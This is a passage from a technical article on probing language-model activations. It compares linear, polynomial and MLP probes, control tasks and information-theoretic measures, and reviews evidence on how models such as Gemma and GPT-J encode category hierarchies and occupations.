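| MLP with 1,000 hidden neurons | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| MLP with 10 hidden neurons | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The large MLP beat the linear probe by a tenth of a percentage point on the real task but by over 21 points on the random one, so its small advantage on the real task is weak evidence about ELMo. It also mislabelled singular proper nouns as plural more often than the linear probe did, as with "Systems" in "Environmental Systems Co." Hewitt and Liang suggest that the MLP detected the plural ending and the proper name separately, then combined them.

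Even with low selectivity, an MLP can find information that a simpler probe misses. On the harder task of identifying which word each word depends on grammatically, an MLP reached 92.8% after Hewitt and Liang had tuned the probes for selectivity, while the simplest probe reached 91.0%. They concluded that the simplest probe could not extract some information about sentence structure.

Control accuracy also depends on the model being probed. In *Probing via Prompting*, Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2022) ran the random-tag test on GPT-2 and on a copy with random weights. An MLP probe scored 69.6% on the trained model and 45.7% on the random copy. If the test measured only the probe's ability to memorise, the two scores should have been similar. Training apparently made words easier to tell apart, which made their random tags easier to learn. A low selectivity score may therefore partly reflect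 how clearly a model encodes each word's identity.

For "politician", a control should assign random labels to whole occupations. A researcher might take 60 occupations, including 20 political offices, and assign a random 20 of them to a fake category. If an MLP learns the fake category nearly as well as the real one, its success with "politician" may come from memorising a list. This control would not have detected the Othello problem, because the MLP there computed a simple rule from two real features rather than memorising squares.

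### Total information and usable information

Some researchers have argued that probes should be as strong as possible. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, treat probing as an estimate of mutual information, which measures how much an activation *R* reduces uncertainty about a label *T*:

*I(T; R) = H(T) − H(T | R) ≥ H(T) − H_q(T | R)*

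Here *H(T)* is the uncertainty about the label before seeing the activation, and *H(T | R)* is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. The true value of *H(T | R)* is unknown, but the average loss of a probe *q*, written *H_q(T | R)*, is an upper bound on it. This loss is the average of −log *q(t | r)*, where *q(t | r)* is the probability the probe gives to the correct label. Each probe therefore gives a lower bound on the mutual information, and the probe with the lowest loss gives the tightest bound. On this view, extracting a property is the same as learning the task, so there is no reason to limit the probe's strength.

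Pimentel and colleagues also showed that if every sentence produces a different activation, the activation identifies the sentence and so contains all the information about the label that the sentence does. An unlimited probe could in effect recover a biography from its activation and infer the person's occupation from the text. The result would be the same for any network that gives each biography a distinct activation, however it arranges politicians in activation space. Pimentel and colleagues accept that the field needs a formal definition of how easy information is to extract.

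They also compared activations with a baseline that uses one fixed vector for each word. For parts of speech, BERT gave higher estimates than the baseline in only five of eleven languages. A similar baseline for biographies would show how much of "politician" a probe can get from individual words such as "senator" without the later layers. *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes* (2020) argues that random labels and random replacements for the representation are equivalent as controls.

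*A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (2020) offers a definition that takes the reader's limits into account. An encrypted message contains full information about an enemy's plans, but someone without the key can't use it. The usable information for a family of probes *V* is

*I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | X)*

where *H_V(Y | X)* is the lowest average loss that any probe in *V* can achieve with the activation *X*, and *H_V(Y)* is the lowest it can achieve without it. If *V* contains every possible function, this becomes ordinary mutual information. In the exclusive-or example with four equally common cases, the activation holds one bit about the label. A linear probe can use none of it, while a probe that can multiply two coordinates can use all of it. "Linearly encoded" then becomes a matter of degree, measured in bits.

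The same calculation also gives a score for each example. *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) notes that this score can be negative, which means the probe would have done better by ignoring the input. For a broad category such as politicians, averaging the scores separately for mayors, senators and monarchs can show whether a linear probe fails on the whole category or only on a few offices.

Another approach counts the cost of the probe as well as its errors. Voita and Titov developed it in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020). Imagine sending someone a list of labels when they already have the activations. A good probe shortens the message because it predicts most labels, but the message must also pay for the probe. The online version does this by training the probe as it goes:

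*L = Σ −log₂ p(yₜ | xₜ, θₜ₋₁)*

At each step, the probe with weights *θₜ₋₁*, trained on the earlier examples, predicts the next label. Encoding the label takes one bit if the probe gives the correct label a probability of 0.5, and about 0.014 bits if it gives 0.99. A probe that needs many examples to learn a category therefore uses many bits in total. The variational version also explicitly counts the bits needed to describe the weights, but *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) explains that the online version usually gives a tighter estimate.

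Description length can differ greatly between two tasks even when accuracy is similar. In one of Voita and Titov's comparisons, an MLP with 500 neurons in each hidden layer scored 97.8% on a linguistic task and 92.1% on its control, but the variational description lengths were 84 and 470 kilobits. With 100 neurons per layer, control accuracy fell to 86.9%, while the description length for the linguistic task stayed at 84 kilobits. Description length therefore depends less than accuracy on the exact size of the probe.

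A short description length doesn't show that an encoding is non-linear, because an MLP should need relatively few examples to learn a simple rule such as an exclusive-or of two clear features. Description length can expose memorising, but the Othello MLP would probably have scored well on it.

### Linear probes can memorise too

Hewitt and Liang's linear probe learned 71% of the random tags, which shows that linear probes have plenty of capacity of their own. In 1965 Thomas Cover worked out how much. For *N* points in general position in *d* dimensions, the number of ways that a flat boundary can divide them into two labelled groups is

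*2 × [C(N − 1, 0) + C(N − 1, 1) + … + C(N − 1, d)]*

where *C(n, k)* is the number of ways to choose *k* items from *n*. For seven points, this gives the 14, 44 and 128 divisions in one, two and six dimensions mentioned earlier. There are 2^*N* possible labellings in total, so dividing by 2^*N* gives the share that a linear probe can fit perfectly. In 4,096 dimensions, a common size for activations in mid-sized language models, the share falls suddenly at around 8,200 points.

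| Number of points | Share of all labellings that a linear probe can fit |
|---|---|
| up to 4,097 | 100% |
| 7,500 | over 99.99% |
| 8,000 | 98.5% |
| 8,194 | 50% |
| 8,500 | 0.05% |

A researcher with one activation for each of 3,000 people could therefore label them at random and still find a flat boundary that perfectly separates the two groups. Accuracy on the training data doesn't show whether "politician" has a direction. The count ignores margins, and random groupings often need boundaries that pass very close to some points. Noise or a penalty on large weights makes such boundaries harder to learn, but doesn't remove the problem.

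The usual remedy is to test the probe on new data, but for a broad category the test must use whole occupations left out of training, as in the earlier example with 25 kinds of politician. Different texts about the same person tend to have similar activations, so a probe that has learned random labels for people can still predict those labels from new texts about them. Testing on new people prevents this, but a probe that has learned a random grouping of 60 occupations would still predict the groups, because new dentists resemble the dentists in the training data.

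The held-out occupations also need to be different enough from those in the training data. If the training data includes mayors, deputy mayors are an easy test. A stricter test would be to train the probe on legislators and test it on ministers and mayors. The researcher should also hold out some non-political occupations, such as lobbyists and civil servants, because a probe that has memorised a list of ordinary jobs might label everything unfamiliar as political.

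### Probes that use products

Polynomial probes fall between linear probes and large MLPs in strength, and can use products of coordinates as well as the coordinates themselves. Lee and Kondor's *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* gives a reason to choose them. An affine change of coordinates replaces every activation *x* with *Ax + b*, which may rotate, stretch and shift the space but preserves the information. If a family of probes could read a category before the change, it should still be able to afterward. Lee and Kondor therefore require that if *f(x)* belongs to the family, *f(Ax + b)* does too. To limit capacity, they also require every probe to be a weighted sum of functions from a fixed, finite list.

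They proved that, apart from the trivial family containing only the zero function, the only families of continuous functions that meet both conditions are those made up of all polynomials up to some degree. Linear probes have degree 1. Degree 2 adds squares and products of pairs of coordinates, which lets a probe detect an exclusive-or of two linear features, the middle of a scale, or membership on a ring around the origin.

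MLP probes with a fixed number of hidden neurons meet one of the theorem's conditions: an affine change of coordinates leaves the set of probes unchanged, because the first layer can absorb it. They fail the other condition, that the sum of two probes must also be in the set, because adding two networks with ten hidden neurons generally produces one with twenty. Even when a set of probes is unaffected by a change of coordinates, the training method can make the result depend on them. If training penalises large weights, stretching a coordinate changes which probes receive a small penalty, even for linear probes.

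A family can be stable and still be too large. In 4,096 dimensions, a full quadratic probe has about 8.4 million weights. Cover's argument applies to these too, so such a probe can fit any labelling of that many points in general position. Lee and Kondor therefore recommend a restricted form that multiplies two linear scores and adds a linear term:

*f(x) = (v₁·x + b₁)(v₂·x + b₂) + w·x + c*

This needs only about 12,300 weights and keeps its form under any affine change of coordinates. A probe that uses only a few selected products of individual coordinates can lose its form, because a single product in one set of coordinates can become a sum of many in another. In one test, Lee and Kondor changed the coordinates and rewrote a full quadratic probe to match, and its predictions stayed the same to within rounding error. A probe limited to 50 products in the original coordinates did far worse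 than always predicting the average.

The restricted form also did better in practice. A full quadratic can express everything that a single product of scores can, but in the subject–verb agreement experiment described earlier, it ranked pairs correctly less often, only 82% to 87% of the time. It scored at least 99.5% on its training data, so it was overfitting.

Lee and Kondor justify requiring affine stability with an argument about the last layer. They note that the right set of coordinate changes may be different in the middle layers, which could allow other families of probes. For a middle layer, degree-2 probes are a convenient choice rather than one the theorem requires.

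### A planted feature that linear probes miss

In 2026 BlueDot, which runs AI safety courses, set a puzzle where an MLP's advantage over a linear probe did reflect a non-linear encoding. The puzzle uses a small classifier that detects eight properties of a short text, such as whether it contains a question, mentions food or names a country. Solvers had to find which property linear probes could not read from a hidden layer of 64 neurons. For seven properties, a linear probe ranked a random positive example above a random negative one at least 99% of the time. For "country" it did so 49% of the time, no better than chance, while an MLP did so 99% of the time.

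The Othello result suggests that "country" could be a combination of other features. One solver tested this by applying "and", "or" and exclusive-or to each pair of the other seven features, which gave 63 combinations. None agreed with "country" more than 51% of the time. However, the test covers only labelled features, so in Othello it would have missed the combination unless the labels included whose turn it was.

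A quadratic probe restricted to the eight directions of greatest variation reached 97%, relying mostly on a single axis close to the direction for "food" (cosine similarity 0.87). Squaring the projection on the food direction was enough to rank the examples correctly 98% of the time. Texts with large projections don't name a country, and they mention food if the projection is positive but not if it is negative. Texts that name a country have projections near zero, and the sign still indicates whether they mention food. "Country" is therefore in the middle of a scale, like the regional officials in the earlier example.

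The classifier's later layers recover "country" with over 95% accuracy, so the network itself can decode the arrangement. New labels would still make everything linear. "Food but no country" lies beyond a threshold at one end of the axis, "neither food nor country" lies beyond one at the other, and a text names a country if it is in neither group. Many non-linear codes can be split into linear features this way. Relabeling helps only if the new labels are simpler or closer to what the network uses, as "mine" and "theirs" were, and it is not obvious that these are either.

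The solver trained a second network with a penalty whenever a linear classifier could detect "country" in a two-dimensional layer. The texts that named a country ended up in two clumps with the other texts between them. A linear probe scored 52% and an MLP 97%. Networks can thus split a category into pieces when training penalizes linear detection, but the experiment doesn't show that ordinary training on biographies creates any similar pressure.

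### Reading the curve for a broad category

To see how probe strength affects the result for "politician", a researcher can plot accuracy for a linear probe, a single product of scores, a full quadratic and MLPs of increasing width. The researcher needs to measure each probe's accuracy separately for new people, for offices absent from training and for a random grouping of occupations. Running the same probes on an untrained network shows how accurate they can be without anything the model has learned.

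If the linear probe does about as well as the strongest probe on offices absent from the training data, a single direction adequately describes membership in the category. The offices may still lie on a curve or in separate clusters, since the plot measures only whether someone is a politician. A gain as small as the tenth of a point in Hewitt and Liang's experiment, when it takes a much larger MLP to get it, is too small to justify a geometric explanation.

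If accuracy rises gradually as the MLP gets wider, this suggests that the probe is assembling the category piece by piece, as in the example with 25 offices. Such a probe would do well on new senators but fail on an office absent from its training data. The model might then store offices along separate directions or in separate regions that have little in common. If accuracy on the random grouping rises just as quickly, even that conclusion is too strong, because the extra neurons may only be helping the probe to memorise.

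When accuracy rises sharply from a linear probe to a degree-2 probe and then levels off, the network probably encodes the concept with a simple non-linear rule, which could be a ring, the middle of a scale or an exclusive-or of linear features. Training separate linear probes on different periods, countries or types of text can reveal a hidden switch like the one in Othello. If no switch appears, the weights of a quadratic probe can show which axes matter, as they did in the puzzle.

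If accuracy falls for the strongest probes, they are usually overfitting, so it helps to plot accuracy on the training data as well. More examples may raise these probes' accuracy without any change in the model. Low accuracy for every probe is also inconclusive, since the probes may be too weak or the labels may not match the distinctions the model makes.

At first, linear probes could barely read the label for either the Othello board or the "country" feature, while an MLP read both almost perfectly. The curve could not show that the Othello board had a simple linear description and the "country" feature didn't. Barez and colleagues advise treating any such gap with caution and testing it with interventions, although the Othello experiments show that an intervention can succeed even when it assumes the wrong geometry.

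## Do language models lay out broad categories in flat shapes?

The best evidence for flat geometry comes from the output layer, where a language model has one fixed vector for each word it can predict. Park and colleagues examined these vectors in Gemma 2B, a small open model from Google, for 957 categories, including animals, foods and scientists. In their account, a broad category is a single vector, its subtypes are the corners of a flat-sided shape, and the category's vector is at right angles to that shape.

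### From directions to vectors

The "animal" direction from Park and colleagues has the same dot product with every animal word. But a direction has no length, so we can't subtract "animal" from "mammal" to see what is left. Park and colleagues therefore set the length of the "animal" vector to the projection that all animal words share.

Right angles need a definition too, because the angles between vectors depend on the choice of units, as noted earlier. Park and colleagues use a rule called the causal inner product, under which concepts that can vary independently, such as the language of a text and the sex of its subject, are at right angles. They approximate this rule by whitening the word vectors:

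*g(y) = Cov(γ)^(−1/2) · (γ(y) − average γ)*

Here *γ(y)* is the original vector of word *y*, and the covariance matrix Cov(*γ*) describes how far all 256,000 word vectors spread in each direction. Whitening centres the vectors on the origin and rescales them so that they spread equally in every direction.

### Animal, mammal and bird

Suppose, in invented numbers, that whitening puts every mammal word at (1, 0), every bird word at (0, 1) and every other word at (0, 0). The category vectors are then:

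| Category | Vector | Dot product with a mammal word | With a bird word | With any other word |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| mammal | (1, 0) | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| bird | (0, 1) | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| animal | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |

The "animal" vector has length 0.71, and every animal word has a projection of 0.71 on it, as the definition requires. Adding (0.5, −0.5) to "animal" gives "mammal", and adding (−0.5, 0.5) gives "bird". Both added vectors are at right angles to "animal", because 0.5 × 0.5 − 0.5 × 0.5 = 0. The step from "mammal" to "bird", (−1, 1), is also at right angles to "animal", so moving an activation along it changes which kind of animal the model favours but not the activation's projection on "animal".

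Park and colleagues proved that the same pattern should hold at every level of a hierarchy, provided the vectors exist. The step from organism to animal, for example, is at right angles to the step from animal to mammal. By Pythagoras's theorem, narrower categories must then have longer vectors, as "mammal" does here.

If we add fish as a third subtype at (0, 0, 1), the three subtypes form a triangle. The "animal" vector becomes (1/3, 1/3, 1/3), which points to the triangle's centre at right angles to its surface. In general, the subtype vectors are the corners of a polytope, a shape with flat sides. Park and colleagues proved that if a model can produce any mix of probabilities for *k* subtypes, the polytope is a simplex, which has *k* corners in *k* − 1 dimensions. Three subtypes can't lie on one line, for instance, because no vector along that line could make fish words more likely without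 also changing the ratio of mammals to birds.

This would mean one direction for being a politician and a separate flat subspace for the office held. Some earlier researchers instead represented hierarchies in hyperbolic space, a curved space that has room for the growing number of branches in a tree. Park and colleagues found no such geometry in the language models they studied.

Xiong (2026), in *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models*, builds flat-sided regions from attributes instead. Each attribute, such as "can fly" or "can hunt", has a direction *d* and a threshold, so it sets one flat boundary. After a shift of the origin that absorbs the thresholds, a concept with the attributes *Y* is the region

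*R(Y) = {v : v·dₘ ≥ 0 for every attribute m in Y}*

A bird of prey must meet all the conditions for a bird and also hunt, so its region has an extra boundary. Broader categories have fewer conditions, so their regions are simpler. By this account, "politician" would be easier to describe than "senator", but only if all politicians share some attributes. Xiong's datasets cover animals, plants, food, events and cognition, but not people.

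### Tests on 957 categories

Park and colleagues took their categories from WordNet, a database that arranges English words by meaning, with "dog" below "mammal" and "mammal" below "animal". They used the 593 noun categories and 364 verb categories that had at least 50 words in Gemma's vocabulary. For each category, they used linear discriminant analysis to look for a direction along which its words lie far from the origin and close together.

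The researchers fitted each vector to 70% of a category's words and tested it on the other 30%. In theory, a word's score divided by the squared length of the vector should be 1 for members of the category and 0 for other words. Held-out members scored close to 1 on average for most noun categories, and random words scored close to 0. When the researchers shuffled the word vectors, so that "dog" might get the vector for "France", held-out members also scored close to 0. Results for LLaMA-3-8B, a larger model from Meta, were similar.

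This is good evidence that a category's words share a direction, but the test is easier than it looks. The word lists include plurals and capitalised forms, so a random split can put "dog" in one part and "dogs" in the other. The split also holds out individual words rather than whole subtypes, so it doesn't test whether an "animal" vector fitted without any birds would still work for birds.

Park and colleagues also calculated how the next word changes when they add the difference between two category vectors to an activation. The table shows the average change in log odds between words from each pair of categories, with the standard deviation across word pairs.

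| Step added | Change between the same two categories | Change between two narrower categories |
|---|---|---|
| plant to animal | 5.13 ± 1.17 | mammal to reptile: −0.06 ± 1.22 |
| fluid to solid | 9.83 ± 1.11 | crystal to food: 0.38 ± 1.54 |
| scientist to contestant | 14.42 ± 0.95 | athlete to player: −0.15 ± 1.14 |

The last row is closest to occupations, because WordNet lists athletes and players under "contestant". Adding the step from scientist to contestant multiplies the odds of a contestant word over a scientist word by about 1.8 million, but on average it barely changes the odds of a player word over an athlete word. But for individual pairs of words, those odds typically shift by a factor of about three in either direction.

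The vectors in this table were fitted without holding out any words. The calculation also uses no text, because adding a given vector to the last activation changes the difference between two words' scores by the same amount in every context. The calculation therefore describes the word vectors, and can't show whether Gemma uses a direction for "scientist" when it reads a biography.

### The same shapes from nonsense

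Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues argue in *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* that the right angles and simplices are trivial in spaces with thousands of dimensions. They ran the same code on emotion words and on five nonsense categories of about 100 unrelated objects each, and both produced the same patterns. Animal categories also produced them when the researchers replaced Gemma's trained word vectors with random numbers.

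The objection is clearly right about simplices. Any three points that don't lie on a line form a triangle, and in 2,048 dimensions a few dozen random points almost always form a simplex. A more informative test is whether words gather near their own corners, especially words that weren't used to place those corners. The plots of animal simplices don't test this, because they used vectors fitted to all the words. The distance of the corners from the centre may also matter. In the comments on an earlier version of the objection, *The Geometry of Feelings and Nonsense in Large Language Models*, a reader reported that words drawn at random from Gemma's vocabulary also formed simplices, but smaller ones than animals did. We would expect this if the vectors of unrelated words largely cancel when averaged.

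The right angles can also come from simple arithmetic. Whitening pushes word vectors towards right angles with one another. Suppose six unrelated words, "dog", "sandwich", "running", "France", "scientist" and "diamond", have vectors of length 1 that are all at right angles. The vector for a group of them is then the average of its members:

- The group of all six has the vector (1/6, 1/6, 1/6, 1/6, 1/6, 1/6).
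- The subgroup of the first three has the vector (1/3, 1/3, 1/3, 0, 0, 0).
- The step from the group to the subgroup is (1/6, 1/6, 1/6, −1/6, −1/6, −1/6).

The dot product of the group's vector with this step is 3/36 − 3/36 = 0, so the two are at right angles. The same is true of any group and any subgroup inside it, even meaningless ones.

In the comments on *The Geometry of Feelings and Nonsense*, one of the original paper's researchers agreed that the first experiments had lacked baselines and described new ones. When the team replaced each category's parent with a random category, the right angles disappeared. But this baseline doesn't answer the objection, because the arithmetic above applies only to groups that contain their subgroups. Subtracting an unrelated vector of equal length gives a result whose cosine with that vector is about −0.7, even when the two started at right angles.

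For a better baseline, the team removed the containment by drawing 70% of the words separately for each category, so the sample for "mammal" included words missing from the sample for "animal". With shuffled word vectors, the cosine between a parent and the step to its subtype moved from 0 to about −0.2. The simple model of unrelated words predicts a similar value, −0.24, when the parent has twice as many words as the subtype. With the real word vectors, the cosine stayed close to 0. Random directions in 2,048 dimensions typically have cosines of about 0.02, so the difference between 0 and −0.2 is large.

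Plurals and capital letters also weaken this result. If "dog" and "dogs" have similar vectors, a sample that lacks one will usually contain the other. With two forms of each word, a 70% sample includes at least one form 91% of the time, which restores most of the containment. Shuffling individual vectors separates "dog" from "dogs", which removes this effect along with the meaning. A fairer baseline would keep all the forms of a word together when shuffling.

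Sibling categories such as "mammal" and "bird" share no words, yet their vectors in Gemma point in similar directions. Park and colleagues found that after shuffling, only pairs in which one category contains the other remained similar, while siblings were nearly at right angles. Without shuffling, siblings therefore share a component that comes from their meaning. This component is larger than the exact theory seems to allow, because bird words should score zero on the vector for "mammal".

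The dispute about emotions fits this explanation. The critics expected joy and sadness to point in opposite directions but presented a plot in which the two seemed to be at right angles. According to the reply, the plot didn't include an estimated vector for joy. When the researcher computed one from the critics' word lists, its cosine with sadness was 0.22. Park and colleagues also argued, according to the critics, that some texts should make both "sad" and "joy" more likely. The critics still worried about steering, since moving away from sadness would not be the same as moving towards joy.

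The simplices are therefore weak evidence for flat geometry, and the right angles are evidence only when the test breaks up the overlap between word lists. The similarity between siblings and the scores of held-out words are better evidence that broad categories have their own directions.

### Where the shared component could come from

A possible reason for this shared component is that related words tend to appear near one another in text. Nava and Wyart (2026), in *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, worked out what geometry this should produce. They started with word2vec, a word-embedding system that learns each word's vector from the words around it. Its vectors depend on a table with one entry for every pair of words:

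*M_ij = (P_ij − P_i P_j) / (½ (P_ij + P_i P_j))*

Here *P_ij* is the probability of finding words *i* and *j* near each other, and *P_i P_j* is what that probability would be if the words were unrelated. An entry is 0 for words that occur together as often as chance predicts, and 1 for words that occur together three times as often as that. In the theory, the dot product of two word vectors approximately equals the entry for that pair.

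Nava and Wyart assume that *M_ij* depends only on the number of steps between two words in the WordNet tree, and that it is positive and falls as this distance grows. On Wikipedia, the average did fall with distance, roughly as 1.967 × e^(−1.235*d*) for words *d* steps apart. Individual pairs deviate from this average, but the proofs leave out those deviations.

The theorems describe the principal components of the word vectors, which are the directions along which the vectors are most spread out, in order of strength. In a tree where every word above the lowest level has two branches, each component either gives the same value to all words at the same level or contrasts the two branches below a single word and gives zero to everything else. This follows from the tree's symmetry. For example, "flower" and "tree" are equally far from "fish", so a component that contrasts them gives "fish"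 a value of zero.

The strongest component gives every word the same sign and so separates no branches. After that, a contrast between two large branches is always at least as strong as the leading contrast between two smaller ones. We can check this for the tree that Nava and Wyart use as an illustration, in which "organism" splits into "plant" and "animal", "plant" into "flower" and "tree", and "animal" into "bird" and "fish". Putting their fitted formula into the table gives these strengths, where strength is the sum of the seven words' squared coordinates along a component:

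| Component | What it separates | Strength |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | no branches | 3.47 |
| 2 | plants from animals | 2.71 |
| 3 and 4 | flower from tree, and bird from fish | 1.80 each |
| 5 to 7 | mainly levels of the tree | 1.06 to 1.73 |

The plant–animal component is stronger because it contrasts two groups of three words, and the words within each group occur near one another, so their contributions add up. Analyses of this kind usually subtract the average of the seven vectors first, and doing so here would make the plant–animal component the strongest.

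The ordering also holds in trees where every word has the same number of branches, even if that number is more than two. In irregular trees, where one branch is larger or deeper than another, the components may not match single splits. Most real hierarchies are irregular, so the theorems apply to them only approximately at best.

### Tests on word2vec and Gemma

To test the predictions, Nava and Wyart selected 11,735 nouns, each with a single entry in Gemma's vocabulary and a single assigned meaning. They sampled regular 15-word trees from WordNet, up to 5,000 per starting word, and compared the leading components with those the distance formula predicts. Their measure is 1 if the first *k* predicted and observed components span the same subspace, and averages *k*/15 if the two sets are unrelated.

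For both word2vec and Gemma 2B, the match was well above a baseline that shuffled the vectors among all the words, and also above a stricter one that shuffled the 15 vectors within each tree. Only 21 starting words had enough descendants for trees of this size. For trees of seven words, 144 had enough, and the match was still better than the stricter baseline for most of them.

The same theory reproduces the right angles that Park and colleagues found. Nava and Wyart built artificial word vectors from the distance formula alone and estimated category vectors by the same method, again with separate 70% samples. Even without noise, the steps from parents to subtypes were nearly, but not exactly, at right angles to the parents. Gemma's own vectors gave a similar result with this word list, in which each word has only one form, so plurals and capital letters can't be the whole explanation.

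This undermines part of each side's argument. The right angles do depend on meaning, because they come from how related words occur together. But a model can have them without any special mechanism for handling hierarchies, since simple statistics about pairs of words are enough. The theory leaves open whether Gemma also uses the arrangement, and it covers the training of word2vec, not of a modern language model.

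### Are broad categories easier to find?

If the theory holds for occupations, broader categories should be easier to find with linear methods. In the earlier example with 25 unrelated kinds of politician, breadth made the category harder to find because the subtypes had nothing in common. If words such as "senator" and "mayor" tend to appear in the same articles, that co-occurrence would give the subtypes something in common.

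Broad categories would also need fewer components than narrow ones. In the tree of organisms, the plant–animal component is enough to separate animals from plants, but identifying birds also requires the bird–fish component. A researcher who keeps only the first few components would keep the broad distinctions and lose the fine ones. Similarly, a small or noisy dataset would blur the difference between a senator and a mayor before it blurred the difference between a politician and a chemist.

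However, the order depends on which words are analyzed. If the set contains only politicians, the first split must distinguish politicians from one another. A strong component also isn't necessarily easier to read, since a probe with enough data can find a category along a weak component.

Occupations may also fit a tree less well than animals do. Politicians differ by country, party and century as well as by office, and these distinctions do not nest inside one another. The word "senator" may occur more often with other words about American politics than with "monarch", regardless of how far apart the words are in WordNet. A researcher could test this by checking whether pairs of occupation words occur together less often in Wikipedia the farther apart they are in the tree. If co-occurrence follows some other pattern, the geometry should change with it. Related work derives curves from the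 same kind of statistics for concepts such as months.

The vocabulary leaves out much of what matters for politicians. Some offices have names of several words, and others have names with several meanings, such as "speaker" and "whip". Names of people are a problem too. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026), which studies such hierarchies inside the network, gives the example of Babe Ruth as a baseball player. The method of Park and colleagues can't handle this example because the name is more than one vocabulary entry.

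The largest gap is between a word's fixed vector and an activation in context. The vector for "senator" is the same in every text, but an activation at the end of a biography may have to combine information from several sentences. Nava and Wyart compared their predictions with activations from the middle layers of Gemma and a small Llama model, but the whole input was a term such as "Animal" or "Sea Turtle". The match was better than the baselines but much weaker than for the vocabulary vectors.

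## What has been measured for occupations and political roles?

The most direct evidence about people and their occupations comes from experiments that trace how the model gets from the activation at the end of a person's name to an occupation.

Non-linear encoding is easy to confuse with non-linear computation. An encoding is non-linear if the activation itself holds occupations in a curved or otherwise non-linear arrangement, while a computation is non-linear if later layers process the activation non-linearly to produce an answer. Either can occur without the other. For example, a model could store two offices along straight directions and then compute whether a person holds exactly one of them, which is a non-linear step. It could also store weekdays on a ring and then apply a linear map, which would turn the ring into another ring or an ellipse.

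### From a name to an occupation

Hernandez, Wattenberg and colleagues (2023), in *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models*, studied facts that link a subject to an object through a relation, such as "Miles Davis", "plays the instrument" and "trumpet". By the middle layers, the activation at the end of a name already holds many facts about the person, and the later layers pick out the one that the prompt asks for. Let *s* be this activation and *F(s)* the last-layer activation from which the model chooses its next word. *F* consists of many non-linear steps, but close to any one subject *s₀* it is approximately

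*F(s) ≈ F(s₀) + J(s − s₀)*

*J* is the Jacobian, a table of slopes that gives how much each number in the output changes when each number in *s* changes slightly. Hernandez and colleagues averaged the slopes and constants over eight examples of a relation, which gave a single map for the whole relation:

*LRE(s) = βWs + b*

LRE stands for linear relational embedding, although the constant *b* makes the map affine. Unlike a probe, *W* needs no training because it is computed from the model's derivatives.

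The researchers used the factor *β* to correct for average slopes that were too small. In the four relations they checked, the true change between two subjects was 2.5 to 4.3 times the change the slopes predicted. For GPT-J, a 2021 model with six billion parameters, they multiplied *W* by a *β* of 2.25. If *F* were exactly affine, its slopes would be the same everywhere and *β* would be 1, so the computation is only roughly linear even where the map works. Part of the mismatch comes from steps in the network that rescale activations to a standard size.

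The researchers scored each map on faithfulness and causality. Faithfulness is how often the map's top word matches the model's top word for subjects not used to build the map. To measure causality, they used an approximate inverse of *W* to calculate a change to *s* intended to make the model give a new answer, then counted how often that answer became the model's top prediction.

They tested 47 relations and, for 48% of them, found maps that matched the model for most subjects. The table shows the GPT-J results for relations that involve jobs or offices.

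| Relation | Possible answers | Faithfulness | Causality |
|---|---|---|---|
| gender associated with an occupation | 2 | 98% | 100% |
| age associated with an occupation | 2 | 68% | 100% |
| usual workplace of an occupation | 24 | 55% | 94% |
| year of a president's birth | 15 | 54% | 84% |
| year of a president's election | 18 | 52% | 91% |
| occupation of a person | 31 | 49% | 66% |
| type of person who does a task | 32 | 49% | 77% |
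| CEO of a company | 287 | 6% | 31% |

The 49% score for a person's occupation is far above the 3% that random guessing among 31 answers would give. But the test includes only people whose occupation GPT-J already gets right, about 130 of the 821 in the dataset. None of the 47 relations covers which political office a person holds. The two about presidents have only years as answers, and the scoring checks only the first token of each answer, which several years can share.

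One example involves a politician, Bill Bradley, who was a professional basketball player and a Princeton graduate before becoming a US senator. The researchers ran the sentence opening "Bill Bradley was a" through GPT-J and applied two affine maps to the same activations. The map for sports gave "basketball", and the map for universities gave "Princeton". An activation for a politician's name can therefore hold several biographical facts at once, each readable with its own map.

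### What the failure on CEOs means

GPT-J correctly named the CEOs of 69 companies, but no linear method the researchers tried matched its answers more than 6% of the time at any layer. They suggest that the model uses a more complicated procedure, possibly spanning several layers, because there are too many possible names to encode linearly at a single layer.

This is good evidence that the computation is not close to affine, but much weaker evidence about the encoding. An affine map that gets every company right almost certainly exists, because GPT-J's activations have 4,096 dimensions, far more than the number of companies in the dataset. The maps that failed were derived from the model's slopes or from a regression on eight examples. Nearly every company in the dataset has a different CEO, so you can't infer a new company's CEO from examples of other companies. Occupations are different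 because thousands of people share each one.

The result also depends on how linearity is scored. Lu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Relational Linearity is a Predictor of Hallucinations*, fitted affine maps by regression and measured how much closer each map brought a subject's activation to the activation of the correct answer. In their examples, the cosine similarity improved by 0.62 for CEOs and by 0.94 for the country of a landmark. CEOs again score as less linear, but the gap is much smaller than it is with faithfulness scores. A map can gain a lot on this measure by moving every company's activation towards the average activation for CEO names, which identifies the kind of answer but not the particular person.

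A third possibility is that the activation at the end of a company's name barely contains the CEO's name. Rohweder, Mülthaler and colleagues (2026) tested this on OLMo-3-7B, an open model, in *Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation*. They averaged the model's slopes over prompts such as "Russia is known for", applied the result to each subject's activation, and ranked every word in the vocabulary. They looked up the rank of the model's answer to a specific question, such as who runs the company. The ranking doesn't depend on the question, so it measures how readily the answer can be read from the subject's activation alone.

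Across 28 relations, maps tended to be more faithful when the answers had better ranks (a rank correlation of 0.74). The median rank was about 7th for a country's capital, 550th for a person's occupation and 32,000th for a company's CEO, and the maps' faithfulness was 88%, 71% and 5%, respectively. The map for CEOs may therefore fail because the company's name does not evoke the answer, rather than because the answer lies on a curve.

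The evidence for this account is mixed. The correlation was weaker in six other models, between 0.43 and 0.69. The ranking also predicts little when there are only two possible answers or when almost every subject has its own answer. Rohweder and colleagues chose the layer and *β* for each map using the same subjects they scored it on. Their 71% for occupations is therefore probably too high, and it doesn't show that OLMo is more linear than GPT-J.

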